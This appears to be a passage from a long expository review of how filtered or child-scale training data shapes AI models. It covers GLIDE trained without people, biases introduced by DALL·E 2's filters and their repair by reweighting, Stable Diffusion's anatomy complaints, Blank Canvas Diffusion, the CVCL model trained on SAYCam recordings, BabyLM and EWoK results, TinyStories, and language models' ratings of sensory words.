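The quality of the pictures matters as well as their subject. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on pictures that imitate how an infant's sight develops. The researchers varied sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity in all seven possible combinations. Imitating the development of contrast sensitivity alone made networks rely more on shape and less on texture. Xu and colleagues' networks had no such early stage, so a network with more infant-like training might generalise differently from objects to faces.

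## Image generators trained without people or nudity

A text-to-image generator makes a picture to match a written description, called the *prompt*. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a common method called *diffusion*. During training, a program adds random noise ε to a captioned picture. The model predicts that noise from the noisy picture xₜ, the caption c and a number t indicating the amount of noise. The error is the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖², where ε_θ is the model's prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the model predicts (150 times for most of GLIDE's published pictures). At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference so that the picture fits the prompt better.

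Generating an image of a person takes more than recognising one. A recogniser can label a photograph correctly because of a face in a window, without having learned how many fingers a hand has. A generator has to determine how many fingers to draw, how the knees bend and where the second arm comes out from behind the back, and a viewer will notice any mistake. The two abilities can also be almost unrelated, as they were for colours and shapes in the Meta and Oxford experiments. So the good results of recognisers pretrained without people are a poor guide to what a generator could do.

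### GLIDE without people

OpenAI withheld the full GLIDE model, which has 3.5 billion parameters, because it thought the model would make it too easy to produce disinformation and fake pictures of real people. It released a smaller model, GLIDE (filtered), with 300 million parameters. The researchers removed pictures of people, violent images and some hate symbols from the smaller model's training data.

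The researchers built the people filter from CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with words. They labelled several thousand random pictures by whether they showed a person, used CLIP to turn three crops of each picture into representations, and trained a classifier on the average of the three. They set its threshold to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures with people. An early version overlooked some people who were poorly lit or partly hidden, and switching to a CLIP network that processed finer detail fixed the cases they had noticed.

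In a check on 1,024 new pictures, the researchers found no people among those the filter had passed, but that result is compatible with 0.3% of passed pictures showing people. The filtered dataset had about 67 million captioned pictures, according to OpenAI's model card (Hugging Face hosts a copy), so as many as 200,000 of them might still have shown people. The filter also examined only the pictures, so a photograph of a birthday cake would have passed even if its caption mentioned somebody's daughter.

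Nichol and colleagues then tried to make the model produce people, using prompts designed to get around the filter, and never got a recognisable human being. The test was informal, but the result fits what users found. A volunteer who put the model online as Replicate's *pyglide* warned that many prompts could not work because OpenAI had removed all the humans.

The researchers had slightly more success when they combined the model with a public version of CLIP trained on unfiltered data. As the picture formed, CLIP scored how well it matched the prompt, and the program adjusted the picture to raise the score. For "a happy person", they produced something like a face. The same CLIP often gave more recognisable results with a generator trained on ImageNet, which contains pictures of people. Apparently, a recogniser trained on pictures of people can help a generator that has never seen them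 to depict people, but only to a limited extent.

### Toys for girls

Removing images of people did not remove all the associations that people had put into the data. GLIDE (filtered) produced more pink toys and stuffed animals for the prompt "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys". It tended to produce church-like buildings for "a religious place", and did so more when the program exaggerated the effect of the prompt.

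This is probably because shops and parents caption pictures of toys with the words "boys" and "girls", and the filter did not remove pictures of toys. The model could therefore associate the word "girl" with pink things even though it could not draw a girl. That association is at best part of a concept of a girl, and a misleading part. Deleting people from the training images is not enough to produce a model without prejudices about people.

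The model's other weaknesses are harder to trace to the filters. It drew orange triangles and recycling symbols less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on OpenAI's full dataset, although none of the filters targeted these. Nichol and colleagues suspect that the smaller amount of training data was the cause. The two models were trained on different collections of images, which also differed in size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the filters.

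### Volunteers put the people back

Clayton Mullis, a contributor to LAION, which publishes very large collections of captioned pictures, set out to restore what OpenAI had removed. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the project fine-tuned GLIDE (filtered) on pictures that included people and called the result Laionide. The project trained the first version on a single consumer graphics card, one picture at a time, and the second on roughly 25 million captioned pictures, using eight much faster processors.

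The second version tended to add watermarks to its pictures, so a third round of fine-tuning used cleaner collections. Schuhmann and colleagues report that this round used about a million captioned pictures, some of them from LAION-5B, while LAION's project page lists about 2.5 million from four other collections.

The volunteers compared the old and new models side by side on prompts such as "People are walking with umbrellas in the rain". They showed the pictures but didn't score how often the bodies came out right, so the comparison is weak evidence about quality. It also doesn't show how much data relearning takes. The project used twenty-five million pictures, more than a third of the number in OpenAI's filtered set, and many of them presumably showed no people. The project would have needed to train another model from scratch on the same pictures to find out whether the old model had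 a head start.

The filter's main weakness as a safety measure was that OpenAI had published the model. Anyone with enough pictures and computing power could continue training it, and no filter applied beforehand could prevent that.

### Filters that removed women

For DALL·E 2, its next image generator, OpenAI filtered out violent and sexual pictures but kept pictures of people. In a post on this work, OpenAI said it set the filters to remove too much rather than too little, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures had not broken any of OpenAI's rules.

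OpenAI tested the filters by training two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full data produced more men than women, while the one trained on the filtered data produced almost only men.

OpenAI suggests two causes. Pictures of women on the web may be sexualised more often than pictures of men, and the filter's own classifiers may have been biased. After filtering, the word "woman" was 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" was 6% less frequent, which confirmed that the filters had affected women more.

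This seems a small change to explain the near-disappearance of female chief executives. An average over the dataset may hide larger losses in some kinds of picture. Exaggerating the effect of the prompt may also enlarge a small imbalance, as it did with GLIDE's churches.

OpenAI did not restore the missing pictures. It gave more weight in training to those that remained and resembled the missing ones:

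1. A simple classifier learns to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset.
2. If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, pictures like it are four times as common there as in the filtered one (0.8 / 0.2 = 4).
3. The picture then counts four times in training, as if the dataset contained four copies of it.

OpenAI deliberately used a simple classifier, which learned the broad kinds of picture that the filter had made less common. A more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, and it then behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples that had shown bias.

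The repair only aims to reproduce the original dataset, in which chief executives were already mostly men. And counting a photograph of a woman twice can restore word frequencies without restoring the poses, ages or clothes in the photographs that were removed.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic sexual and hateful images. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the change made the training set larger and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women. When a prompt didn't specify what people looked like, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young. OpenAI describes similar tendencies in DALL·E 2, so the looser filters are not an obvious cause.

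An early version also sometimes sexualised people, particularly women, in response to innocent prompts, such as one about a picnic in a park. OpenAI dealt with this partly by checking finished pictures and redoing those that failed. It also had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to ask for a wider variety of people. This rewriting makes the training data harder to judge from the outside, because variety in pictures of veterinarians may come from ChatGPT's prompts rather than from what the image model learned.

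### Distorted bodies in Stable Diffusion

A nudity filter might also make a generator worse at drawing clothed people. This is the usual complaint about Stable Diffusion, a series of generators from Stability AI that users can download and modify.

Stability AI filtered adult images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users that it could not let the model generate both images of children and pornography, because that combination was a recipe for disaster (Fortune, 2022). When some users accused the company of censorship, Mostaque replied that they could fine-tune the model on adult material themselves (The Decoder).

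In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI soon conceded that the filter had drastically reduced the number of people in the dataset, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. It also said that pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved. For version 2.1, the company fine-tuned version 2.0 on data selected with a less aggressive filter, which still removed adult content but rejected fewer harmless pictures. It claimed that anatomy and hands had improved.

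This is the best evidence for the users' complaint because it comes from the people who chose the filter, but it isn't a controlled test. Stability AI lists three changes in version 2.1 (more data, more training and the looser filter), and any of them could have improved the hands. Comparing version 2.0 with the first version doesn't isolate the filter's effect either, because 2.0 also had a new prompt encoder.

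Users had already made at least one wrong guess about version 2.0, if Mostaque is right. Prompts naming the artist Greg Rutkowski no longer worked as before, and some users concluded that the company had removed artists' pictures from the data. Mostaque attributed the change to how the new version encoded prompts.

The complaints returned in June 2024 with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a model with two billion parameters. Users who asked for images of women lying on grass got bodies with tangled limbs. The news site 404 Media described mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reported that many users again blamed the removal of adult images.

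Stability AI admitted that the model was disappointing. In the company's internal tests, the new model had done better than an earlier one, SDXL, on detail and overall quality, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3*. Evidently, either the tests had included too few images of people lying down or nobody had looked closely at those images. In October, the company announced version 3.5 with a picture of a woman lying on grass. In a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024), it conceded that the earlier release "didn't fully meet our standards" but gave no cause.

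The users' explanation is plausible. A nudity filter probably rejects more pictures of people lying down than of people standing, which would leave the model with few examples of people lying down. But Techzine called the explanation speculation, and the research it cited on the effects of filters was about version 2.0. Testing the explanation properly would require training Stable Diffusion 3 Medium twice on the same number of pictures, once with the filter and once without, and counting the badly formed bodies each version produces.

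### Paintings from a model trained on photographs

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) ran a more careful experiment on a different subject. They trained a generator, Blank Canvas Diffusion, only on photographs, then tested how many paintings it needed to imitate an artist.

The researchers removed photographs from a large collection if their captions contained art-related words or if they had a high CLIP score for terms such as "painting". This left 9.1 million. In random samples of 10,000, one of the researchers counted 315 pictures containing art before filtering and about 70 afterwards, most of them sculptures, logos and installation art. At that rate, the whole dataset would still contain about 65,000 pictures with art in them, though hardly any would be paintings. The model interpreted prompts using a network trained only on text. It could therefore receive whatever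 that network had learned about the word "cubism", but no information about how a cubist picture looks.

Ren and colleagues next chose 17 artists and between 9 and 50 paintings by each. For every artist they trained an *adapter*, here a small set of extra numbers added to the generator, whose own numbers stayed fixed. The training error had two parts:

- The first part was the ordinary diffusion error on the paintings, with a phrase such as "in the style of V* art" added to each caption. V* stands for a made-up word.
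- The second part, multiplied by 50, penalised the adapter for changing the model's predictions when the phrase was absent.

Including the second part raised the average style score on one task from 0.14 to 0.29. The adapter presumably needed that part to learn which features belonged to the style and which to the scene.

In one study, 42 participants compared Blank Canvas's images with those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had learned from hundreds of millions of pictures, many of them art. When Stable Diffusion received only the artist's name, participants preferred Blank Canvas's style 76.2% of the time. This comparison favoured Blank Canvas, since its adapter had been trained on the artist's paintings. In a fairer comparison, both models had adapters and restyled existing pictures, and they did about equally well.

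Previous exposure to art still helped with another method, StyleAligned, which copies a style without further training. It scored 0.47 for style with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with Blank Canvas. Participants chose Blank Canvas with its adapter over StyleAligned with Stable Diffusion only 31.5% of the time.

Paintings that slipped into the training data probably don't explain the adapter's success. The researchers searched for an artificial word that would make each unmodified model produce images in Van Gogh's style. They found one for Stable Diffusion but not for Blank Canvas. They also estimated which training pictures contributed most to each result. For a picture in the style of Picasso, the top five were all paintings, while for Matisse and Roy Lichtenstein the top ones were ordinary photographs. These estimates are approximate, but they fit the idea that the model had already learned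 much of what it needed from photographs.

A generator trained without people would probably need more help than Blank Canvas did. Blank Canvas had already learned to draw streets, boats and people from photographs, so the adapter mostly had to change colours, edges and brushwork. GLIDE (filtered) hadn't learned to draw bodies, so it would have to learn which parts a body has and how they fit together. Laionide used millions of pictures, so we can't tell from it whether a few dozen would have been enough.

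Blank Canvas also had some trouble with arrangement. With the painter Alan Kenny's permission, the researchers trained an adapter on 11 of his works and showed him the results. He recognised the gradation of landscapes and shapes typical of his work and thought his acquaintances would take the pictures for his. But he found the composition weak.

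## Models trained on as little as a child gets

The image collections in the preceding experiments left out a subject but still held hundreds of thousands of pictures or more. A young child's data is full of people, who feed, carry and talk to the child, but there is very little of it by the standards of machine learning. Models trained on comparable amounts of video or text learned the names of many household objects and a good deal of grammar. There is little evidence that they learned much about people, partly because so few of the tests were about people.

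### A camera on one child's head

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used recordings from SAYCam, a collection of video from three children. They chose one child, known as S, who wore a head-mounted camera for an hour or two a week. They used 61 hours of video, recorded when S was between 6 and 25 months old, with 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. They estimate that this is about 1% of the time S spent awake.

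Their model, CVCL, consists of two networks. One turns a video frame into a representation. It had learned from this child's video alone, and the researchers then kept all of it fixed except the last layer. The other network gives each word its own list of numbers and averages the lists for all the words in an utterance, so it ignores word order. *Contrastive learning* connects the two networks:

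1. The program takes a small batch of frames, each paired with something that was said at about the same moment.
2. It calculates the similarity between every frame and every utterance in the batch.
3. It calculates the same error that MoCo-v2 used on the photographs in PASS, with an utterance in place of the second crop. For the first frame, this is −log [exp(v₁·u₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(v₁·uⱼ/τ)], where v₁ represents the frame, u₁ its own utterance and each uⱼ an utterance in the batch, and τ is 0.07. The program also compares each utterance with all the frames, and averages the results.
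4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce this error, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart.

Suppose a batch contains two pairs. In one, S sees a ball and hears "throw the ball", and in the other, S sees a crib and hears "back in your crib". Early in training, the frame with the ball might have a similarity of 0.20 to "throw the ball" and 0.25 to "back in your crib". The fraction in the formula is then 0.33 and the error is 1.11. If training changes the similarities to 0.40 and 0.10, the fraction rises to 0.99 and the error falls to 0.01.

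Many real pairs of words and images are misleading. For example, a parent may ask about a ball that is in another room. The method works only if the word "ball" coincides with the sight of a ball more often than with the sight of other things.

### What the model could name

Vong and colleagues tested the model much as psychologists test infants. They gave it a word and four pictures, and it chose the picture most similar to the word. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The first test used frames from the child's videos and 22 words, with 100 trials per word. The second used 64 words and pictures of single objects on a white background.

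| Model | Child's own video | Objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CVCL with utterances and frames shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL with an untrained image network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Probe trained on labelled frames | 81.6% | 90.7% |

Shuffling kept the same frames and sentences but broke the connection between them, and CVCL's score dropped almost to chance. The model had therefore learned from words and sights occurring together.

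On the child's own video, CVCL came close to CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures. The test may have lowered CLIP's score, since a frame labelled "room" can also show a table and a floor. The probe did better than either, but it was trained on thousands of labelled frames from the same videos. With only 1% of the labels, it scored 65.9%. The researchers estimate that one labelled example is worth at least seven examples from ordinary speech.

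The second test comes closer to measuring whether the model has a general idea of a ball or a spoon. CVCL scored above 50% for 16 of the 64 words and above chance for another 42, but its average was far below CLIP's. Some words were very rare in the recordings. "Pizza" and "kayak" had three examples each, compared with 481 for "ball".

### Hands, feet and sand

CVCL did well on words such as "car" and "crib", whose examples look much alike, and worse on "toy" and "hand", whose examples vary a lot. It also struggled with "hand" because the adults mostly talked about hands when S was playing with sand, so the model associated both "hand" and "sand" with pictures of sand. A child who made this mistake could correct it by looking at the hand holding the spade, or by having someone take hold of that hand.

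"Hand" and "foot" were the only body parts among the 22 words, and neither test included a word for a person, such as "baby" or "mummy". The researchers had chosen common objects and places. The experiment shows that one child's recordings are enough to learn some names of things, but not whether they are enough to learn to recognise people.

In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the experiment with all three SAYCam children, using about 500 hours of video and automatic transcripts. Their new 41-word test included seven body parts: arm, finger, foot, hair, knee, leg and shoulder. The best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%, with chance again at 25%. The paper gives only average scores, so we don't know whether the models could distinguish a knee from a shoulder.

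Words for people were again missing from the test. Vong and Lake kept only very concrete words that appeared in all three children's recordings and had at least ten clear examples in each child's test videos. A word like "mummy" fits such a test badly because it refers to a different woman in each home. But a separate test for each child could measure whether the model can tell that child's mother from other women.

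Vong and Lake also tested each model only on video from the same child it had learned from. A model trained on one household has seen few people, many of them repeatedly. It might treat a beard or glasses as part of what makes someone a person, and a test in the same household would not expose the error.

More recordings of the same child helped only a little. A model trained on roughly three times as many utterances from S was 63.2% accurate on the original 22 words, compared with 61.6% for the first model. The new videos presumably showed much the same rooms and toys.

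The content of the recordings seems to have mattered more than their length. The model trained on child A's recordings did worst, although SAYCam has 141 hours from A and 137 from child Y, according to *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020). After watching some of the videos, Vong and Lake suspected that the adults around A often discussed things out of view, and contrastive learning gets little from such talk.

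Some children learn a lot from overheard speech. In *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, Foushee and Srinivasan (2024) studied infants among the Tseltal, a Mayan people in Mexico, where adults seldom address babies. The infants knew common nouns, as well as greetings that they could have learned only by overhearing. A greeting doesn't name an object that a model could find in a picture. To learn what it means, an infant probably has to notice who has arrived and what people do when they meet.

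### Grammar from ten million words

Researchers who work with text alone can more easily match the number of words a child hears. In the BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, participants train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. According to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), children hear 10 million words in their first two to five years and 100 million by about age 12.

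The organisers provide a corpus, though entrants can use their own. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of the 100-million-word version. The largest parts are conversations with young children (28.4 million words), children's stories (25.5 million), film subtitles (21.8 million) and Simple English Wikipedia (15.3 million). The amount is realistic for a child, but much of the content, such as the encyclopaedia articles, is not.

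BLiMP, the challenge's main grammar test, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other contains an error, as in "the dogs near the gate are barking" and "the dogs near the gate is barking". The model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the small models entered came close to the performance of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on vastly more text. The organisers' main models had about 31 million parameters for the 10-million-word track and about 120 million for the 100-million-word track.

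### Facts that nobody states

EWoK, short for Elements of World Knowledge, tests models on basic facts about objects, space and social life. Like BLiMP, it compares the probabilities a model assigns to different sentences. For example, given that Anna is teaching Ben, a model should assign a higher probability to "Ben is learning from Anna" than to "Anna is learning from Ben." Both sentences are grammatical, so choosing correctly requires some knowledge of teaching.

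Here the BabyLM models did little better than guessing. In Charpentier and colleagues' charts for 2025, scores range from about 47% to 58%, with chance at 50%. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that the baseline for that year's interaction track, in which models learned with feedback from a larger model, scored 72.16% on BLiMP but close to chance on EWoK.

The challenge kept EWoK as an official task for 2026, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026). The organisers scheduled that year's workshop for late October, so the evidence so far comes from individual papers. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a model with 125 million parameters trained on 100 million words of French. It scored between 49.86% and 50.95% on 2,200 translated EWoK items, where guessing would score between 47.9% and 52.1% about 95% of the time. These scores include those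 from three attempts to help the model: training it on relevant Wikipedia articles, giving it facts from a dictionary, and adding retrieved text to each prompt.

The paper concludes that world knowledge can't be taught at this scale, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one model. Translation may also have distorted the test results. The model scored 34% on a translated supplement to BLiMP, well below chance, because the correct sentences tended to contain rarer words. If something similar happened with EWoK, the model could know more than its score suggests.

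A child's corpus might teach grammar more easily than facts because nearly every sentence is an example of grammar. Any single fact about teaching, hiding or falling comes up much less often, and speakers tend to leave out what everyone present already knows. A parent might tell a child to hold on tight, for example, without explaining that people fall and that falling hurts.

The low scores may have causes other than limited data. The models also have fewer parameters than the large Llama model they are compared with, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The test may also be too crude for models this weak. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK as supplementary because its results look noisier than those of other tests. Charpentier and colleagues mention one entry that reported a gain of about 20% on EWoK from splitting words into meaningful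 parts, such as "un-" and "happy". If that gain is real, the amount of text isn't the only limit. The average over all of EWoK also mixes facts about people with facts about boxes and pianos, so it doesn't show how the models did on the social questions alone.

According to Charpentier and colleagues, BabyLM researchers separately tested whether models could distinguish replies that follow conversational norms from replies that break them. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but all of them did worse than children. The models had the most trouble judging whether a reply gave the right amount of information. That judgment depends on what the listener already knows, so it is closer than grammar to understanding people.

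The models did pick up some things about people that the organisers had not intended. Choshen and colleagues report that models trained on the official corpus could produce hate speech, and that an analysis found the corpus more toxic than the training data of larger models such as BERT. Some of the text in the corpus was racist or sexualised. A model can evidently repeat hostile sentences about groups of people before it can reliably answer simple questions about the world. The organisers released a cleaned version of the corpus for 2026.

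### Stories for three-year-olds, written by GPT-4

Small models look far more capable in *TinyStories* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft. Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write very short stories using only words that typical three- and four-year-olds understand. To keep the stories from being too alike, they required each one to include a few randomly chosen words, and sometimes a feature such as a dialogue or a bad ending.

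Models trained on the stories could continue a new one for several paragraphs in nearly faultless English, even with fewer than 10 million parameters. Eldan and Li contrast them with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 125 million parameters, learned from ordinary web text and seldom stays coherent for long. They also gave the models prompts that required a little reasoning about characters. In one, a girl likes cats and dogs, asks her mother for a dog and is refused, and the model has to say what she asks for instead. Larger models in the series handled such prompts better.

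This seems to conflict with the EWoK results, because writing a good story about a girl and her mother requires some facts about what people want. But the two kinds of model were trained on very different text. The small model learned from stories written by GPT-4, which had itself learned from an enormous amount of human writing. When a boy in one of these stories loses his toy, he cries, a friend helps him look for it, and the narrator explains how everyone feels. GPT-4 selected the events, put them in a sensible order, and spelled out motives that a parent talking to a child would leave unsaid. So although the small model was never trained on the web text itself, it learned from a summary of what GPT-4 had extracted from that text.

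TinyStories is a poor test of what a small amount of experience can teach. Its roughly two million stories contain more words than BabyLM allows. GPT-4 also graded the small models' stories, so a model could do well by writing the way GPT-4 writes. The experiment does show that a model needs few parameters to write coherently about people in a simplified world. BabyLM models may therefore be limited more by their data than by their size, though continuing a familiar kind of story is easier than answering EWoK's questions.

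A fairer comparison would train the same model on the same number of words from real children's books or recorded family conversation. BabyLM entries come close to this comparison. Charpentier and colleagues found that mixtures of natural and machine-written text worked better than either kind alone, and that simplified text helped only if the corpus stayed varied. Machine-written stories apparently lack something useful that ordinary text contains.

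A larger model can also help indirectly. In the winning entry of the 2025 interaction track, a small model wrote story endings, and a Llama model scored them for readability, coherence and creativity. The small model was never given Llama's own text. With less than a million words of this practice, it improved about as much as a model trained on 100 million words, particularly in keeping a story coherent. Under the challenge's rules this counted as very little data, but the scores conveyed some of what Llama had learned about good stories.

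### A child has more than recordings

Critics object that a child, unlike CVCL, has a body, can reach for things and ask for them, and may be prepared by evolution to attend to faces, voices and moving objects. A psychologist could accept every CVCL result and still deny that children learn words in the same way.

Vong and colleagues concede that their model did not learn under the same conditions as a child. It learned from separate still frames, which probably makes verbs hard to learn. It read transcripts, which mark the boundaries between words but leave out tone of voice. It could not act, and it went through the same recordings up to 400 times. They also say that the links between words and people's beliefs and intentions were outside the scope of their study. They claim only that simple associative learning, without built-in rules about what words can mean, is enough to make a real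 start on naming things.

Even this claim needs a qualification, which they also make. The child, S, moved the camera, turning towards interesting things and holding them up close, and adults named what S was looking at. If S was born with a tendency to look at certain things, the recordings reflect it. CVCL benefited from S's preferences, though it had none of its own.

Later work has tested some of the objections. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) cites an argument by Bowers that training so unlike a child's undermines any conclusion about how children think. In response, the paper describes a model trained on the recordings only once, in the order the child experienced them, and reports that the model still learned to match words with objects. Repeated passes over the recordings therefore aren't essential, but the experiment doesn't address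 the objection that the model has no body.

*Objects Before Words* (2026) gave a model one of the biases that children may be born with, a tendency to divide a scene into objects and follow them over time. Accuracy rose by a modest 2.6 points on a 15-category version of the first CVCL test. The bias concerned objects in general. An interest in people might matter more for learning about people, but the experiments on monkeys and networks reared without faces did not establish how much of that interest is inborn.

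The evidence that bodily experience helps children learn language is also incomplete. *Consensus Paper*, a review of how bodily experience and social situations shape language learning, argues that touch, movement and emotion give children something to attach word meanings to. It acknowledges that most of the studies tested single words in artificial tasks, and that researchers have either not found these effects in younger children or not looked for them. It also stresses that children learn language face to face, mostly about things that are present. A text corpus lacks this setting, and SAYCam records only part of it.

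Attempts to add pictures or feedback to BabyLM models have had little success. Choshen and colleagues say that no entry using pictures beat the organisers' own models, and that no entry using feedback beat the best text-only ones. They have since merged both tracks into the main competition. These results are only weak evidence that sight and interaction don't matter, because few teams entered the picture track, and Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the ready-made image representations they supplied limited the models' performance.

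Better recordings could help separate these explanations. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) trained models on recordings from all three SAYCam children and describes BabyView, a newer, larger and still growing collection of the same kind. With more families, researchers could train a model on some children's recordings and test it on people it has never seen. BabyView's cameras also have motion sensors, so a model could learn how the view changes when the child turns its head, though the sensors don't record what the child's hands feel.

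## What models that have only text know of bodies and senses

A text-only large language model is trained on far more words about people than any child hears. Everything it learns about hunger, sunburn, childbirth and sore feet comes from those words. It cannot recognise a person in a photograph, because it takes only words as input, so researchers test it through words. They ask it how strongly people experience a flower by smell, or compare its representations of colour words with measurements of how people see colours.

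### How word counts can hold facts

Suppose 1% of the passages in a collection contain the word "January" and 1% contain "ski". If the two words were unrelated, about 100 passages per million would contain both. If the real count is 200, the words occur together twice as often as chance predicts. A common measure of association is the logarithm of this ratio, log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), where Pᵢⱼ is the share of passages with both words, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the shares with each. Here it is log 2, or about 0.69. The measure is zero for unrelated words and negative for words that occur together less often than by chance.

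The table gives invented values for four months and two seasonal words.

| | "ski" | "blossom" |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0.69 | 0 |
| April | 0 | 0.69 |
| July | −0.69 | 0 |
| October | 0 | −0.69 |

These pairs of numbers, plotted as points, put the months on a circle in calendar order. January is 0.98 from both April and October, and 1.39 from July. No passage had to state that April comes between January and July, or even mention two months together.

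Real models use many thousands of context words and compress the table into fewer numbers per word. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved that a circle appears whenever the association between two months depends only on the time between them. A month's two main coordinates are then the cosine and sine of its place in the year. Real text nearly meets this condition. For example, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) notes that January and February occur together about as often as November and December.

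The researchers also took counts of how often words occur together in English Wikipedia and deleted those for pairs of months. The remaining counts still placed the months in a circle in the right order (the researchers left out May, presumably because it is also a verb). A few strongly seasonal words were enough to rebuild the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Large language models had similar circles in their representations, and American states were arranged roughly as on a map.

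A model can learn the order of the months and the rough layout of a country from text alone, but all it learns about the cold of January is that the word "January" appears near "ski" and similar words.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of words with people's to find out how much the models know about bodies and senses. This is a different Xu from the one who trained networks without faces. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500. The 4,442 words common to both ranged from concrete ones like "flower" to abstract ones like "justice".

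The ratings covered 18 features in three groups:

- Seven were not directly about the senses: how good or bad the thing is, how exciting, how much in control the word makes people feel, how large the thing is, whether people associate it with men or women, how concrete it is and how easily people can imagine it.
- Six were sensory: touch, hearing, smell, sight, taste and sensations from inside the body.
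- Five were about action: how much people experience the thing by using the legs, the arms, the mouth, the torso or the rest of the head.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini nearly the same instructions as the human raters received. The models at first replied that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience something instead of how much "you" do.

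The first measure was Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the model and people rank the words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. GPT-3.5, which had learned from text alone, scored 0.90 for how good or bad things are, 0.71 for concreteness and 0.64 for excitement. GPT-4 scored 0.93, 0.93 and 0.64. All four models did worse on the senses and actions, but some of these results were still fairly good. GPT-4 scored 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm.

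People also disagree with one another about words, which limits how well any model could do. The second measure therefore compared each run of a model with individual raters to test whether the model agreed with a rater less than another rater did. The table shows the number of features for which there was no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Trained on | Non-sensory (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
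|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and pictures | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and pictures | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither text-only model reached the human level on any sense or any kind of action.

The third measure combined the features in each group. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people consider pasta more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. The researchers calculated how far apart the ratings were for every pair of words, then checked whether the same pairs were close together for people and models. OpenAI's models were only slightly worse on the senses than on the non-sensory features, but much worse on actions. Google's models were much worse on both the senses and actions, with no reliable difference between the two. So the finding that actions are hardest rests mainly on OpenAI's models.

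Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness on actions. People may seldom describe their movements, or this knowledge may depend on the experience of moving. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. The pattern stayed almost the same when the researchers controlled for concreteness, so the amount of concrete vocabulary doesn't explain it.

### What pictures changed

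GPT-4 and Gemini had pictures in their training data, so the researchers tested whether these models improved most on features related to sight. People's ratings of how easily they can imagine a thing correlate at 0.69 with their ratings of how strongly they experience it by sight, while taste ratings correlate with sight ratings at 0.01. The strength of a feature's correlation with sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Touch improved as well, which makes sense because people can usually see the things they touch.

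This comparison is suggestive but not controlled. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on pictures, and the companies keep the details secret. DeepSeek-V3, which works only with text, later did about as well as GPT-4 on the same ratings, so models can evidently improve without pictures.

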